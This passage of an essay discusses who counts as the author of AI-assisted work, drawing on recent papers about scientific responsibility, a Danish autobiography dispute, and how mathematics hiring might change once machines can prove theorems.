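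Bubeck has a point about fairness, but readers who get stuck on a step can't tell from a company's name whom to ask. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that the human scientists must answer such questions, because AI can't be morally responsible for its contribution. A proof checker weakens part of this argument, since a proof that passes Lean is correct whether or not anyone vouches for it, but someone still has to explain why the proof works and what it is good for.

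If an author is the person who answers for the work, authors can also use AI. When the Danish entrepreneur Martin Thorborg used AI to help with his autobiography, the country's culture minister said he hadn't written the book himself. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, replies that authorship depends on whether he can understand, evaluate and answer for the book. That seems a reasonable test for an autobiography, where readers mostly want to know whether the events happened and what the author thinks of them. It would satisfy fewer readers of poetry, who may care who chose the words.

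If machines can prove theorems, a list of publications also becomes weaker evidence of what a mathematician can do. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that universities rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations when they hire. They expect the profession to care less about who published a result first and more about understanding, judgement and vision. A department that followed their advice would pay for someone who can explain mathematics and decide what to study next, even if a machine proved the theorems.
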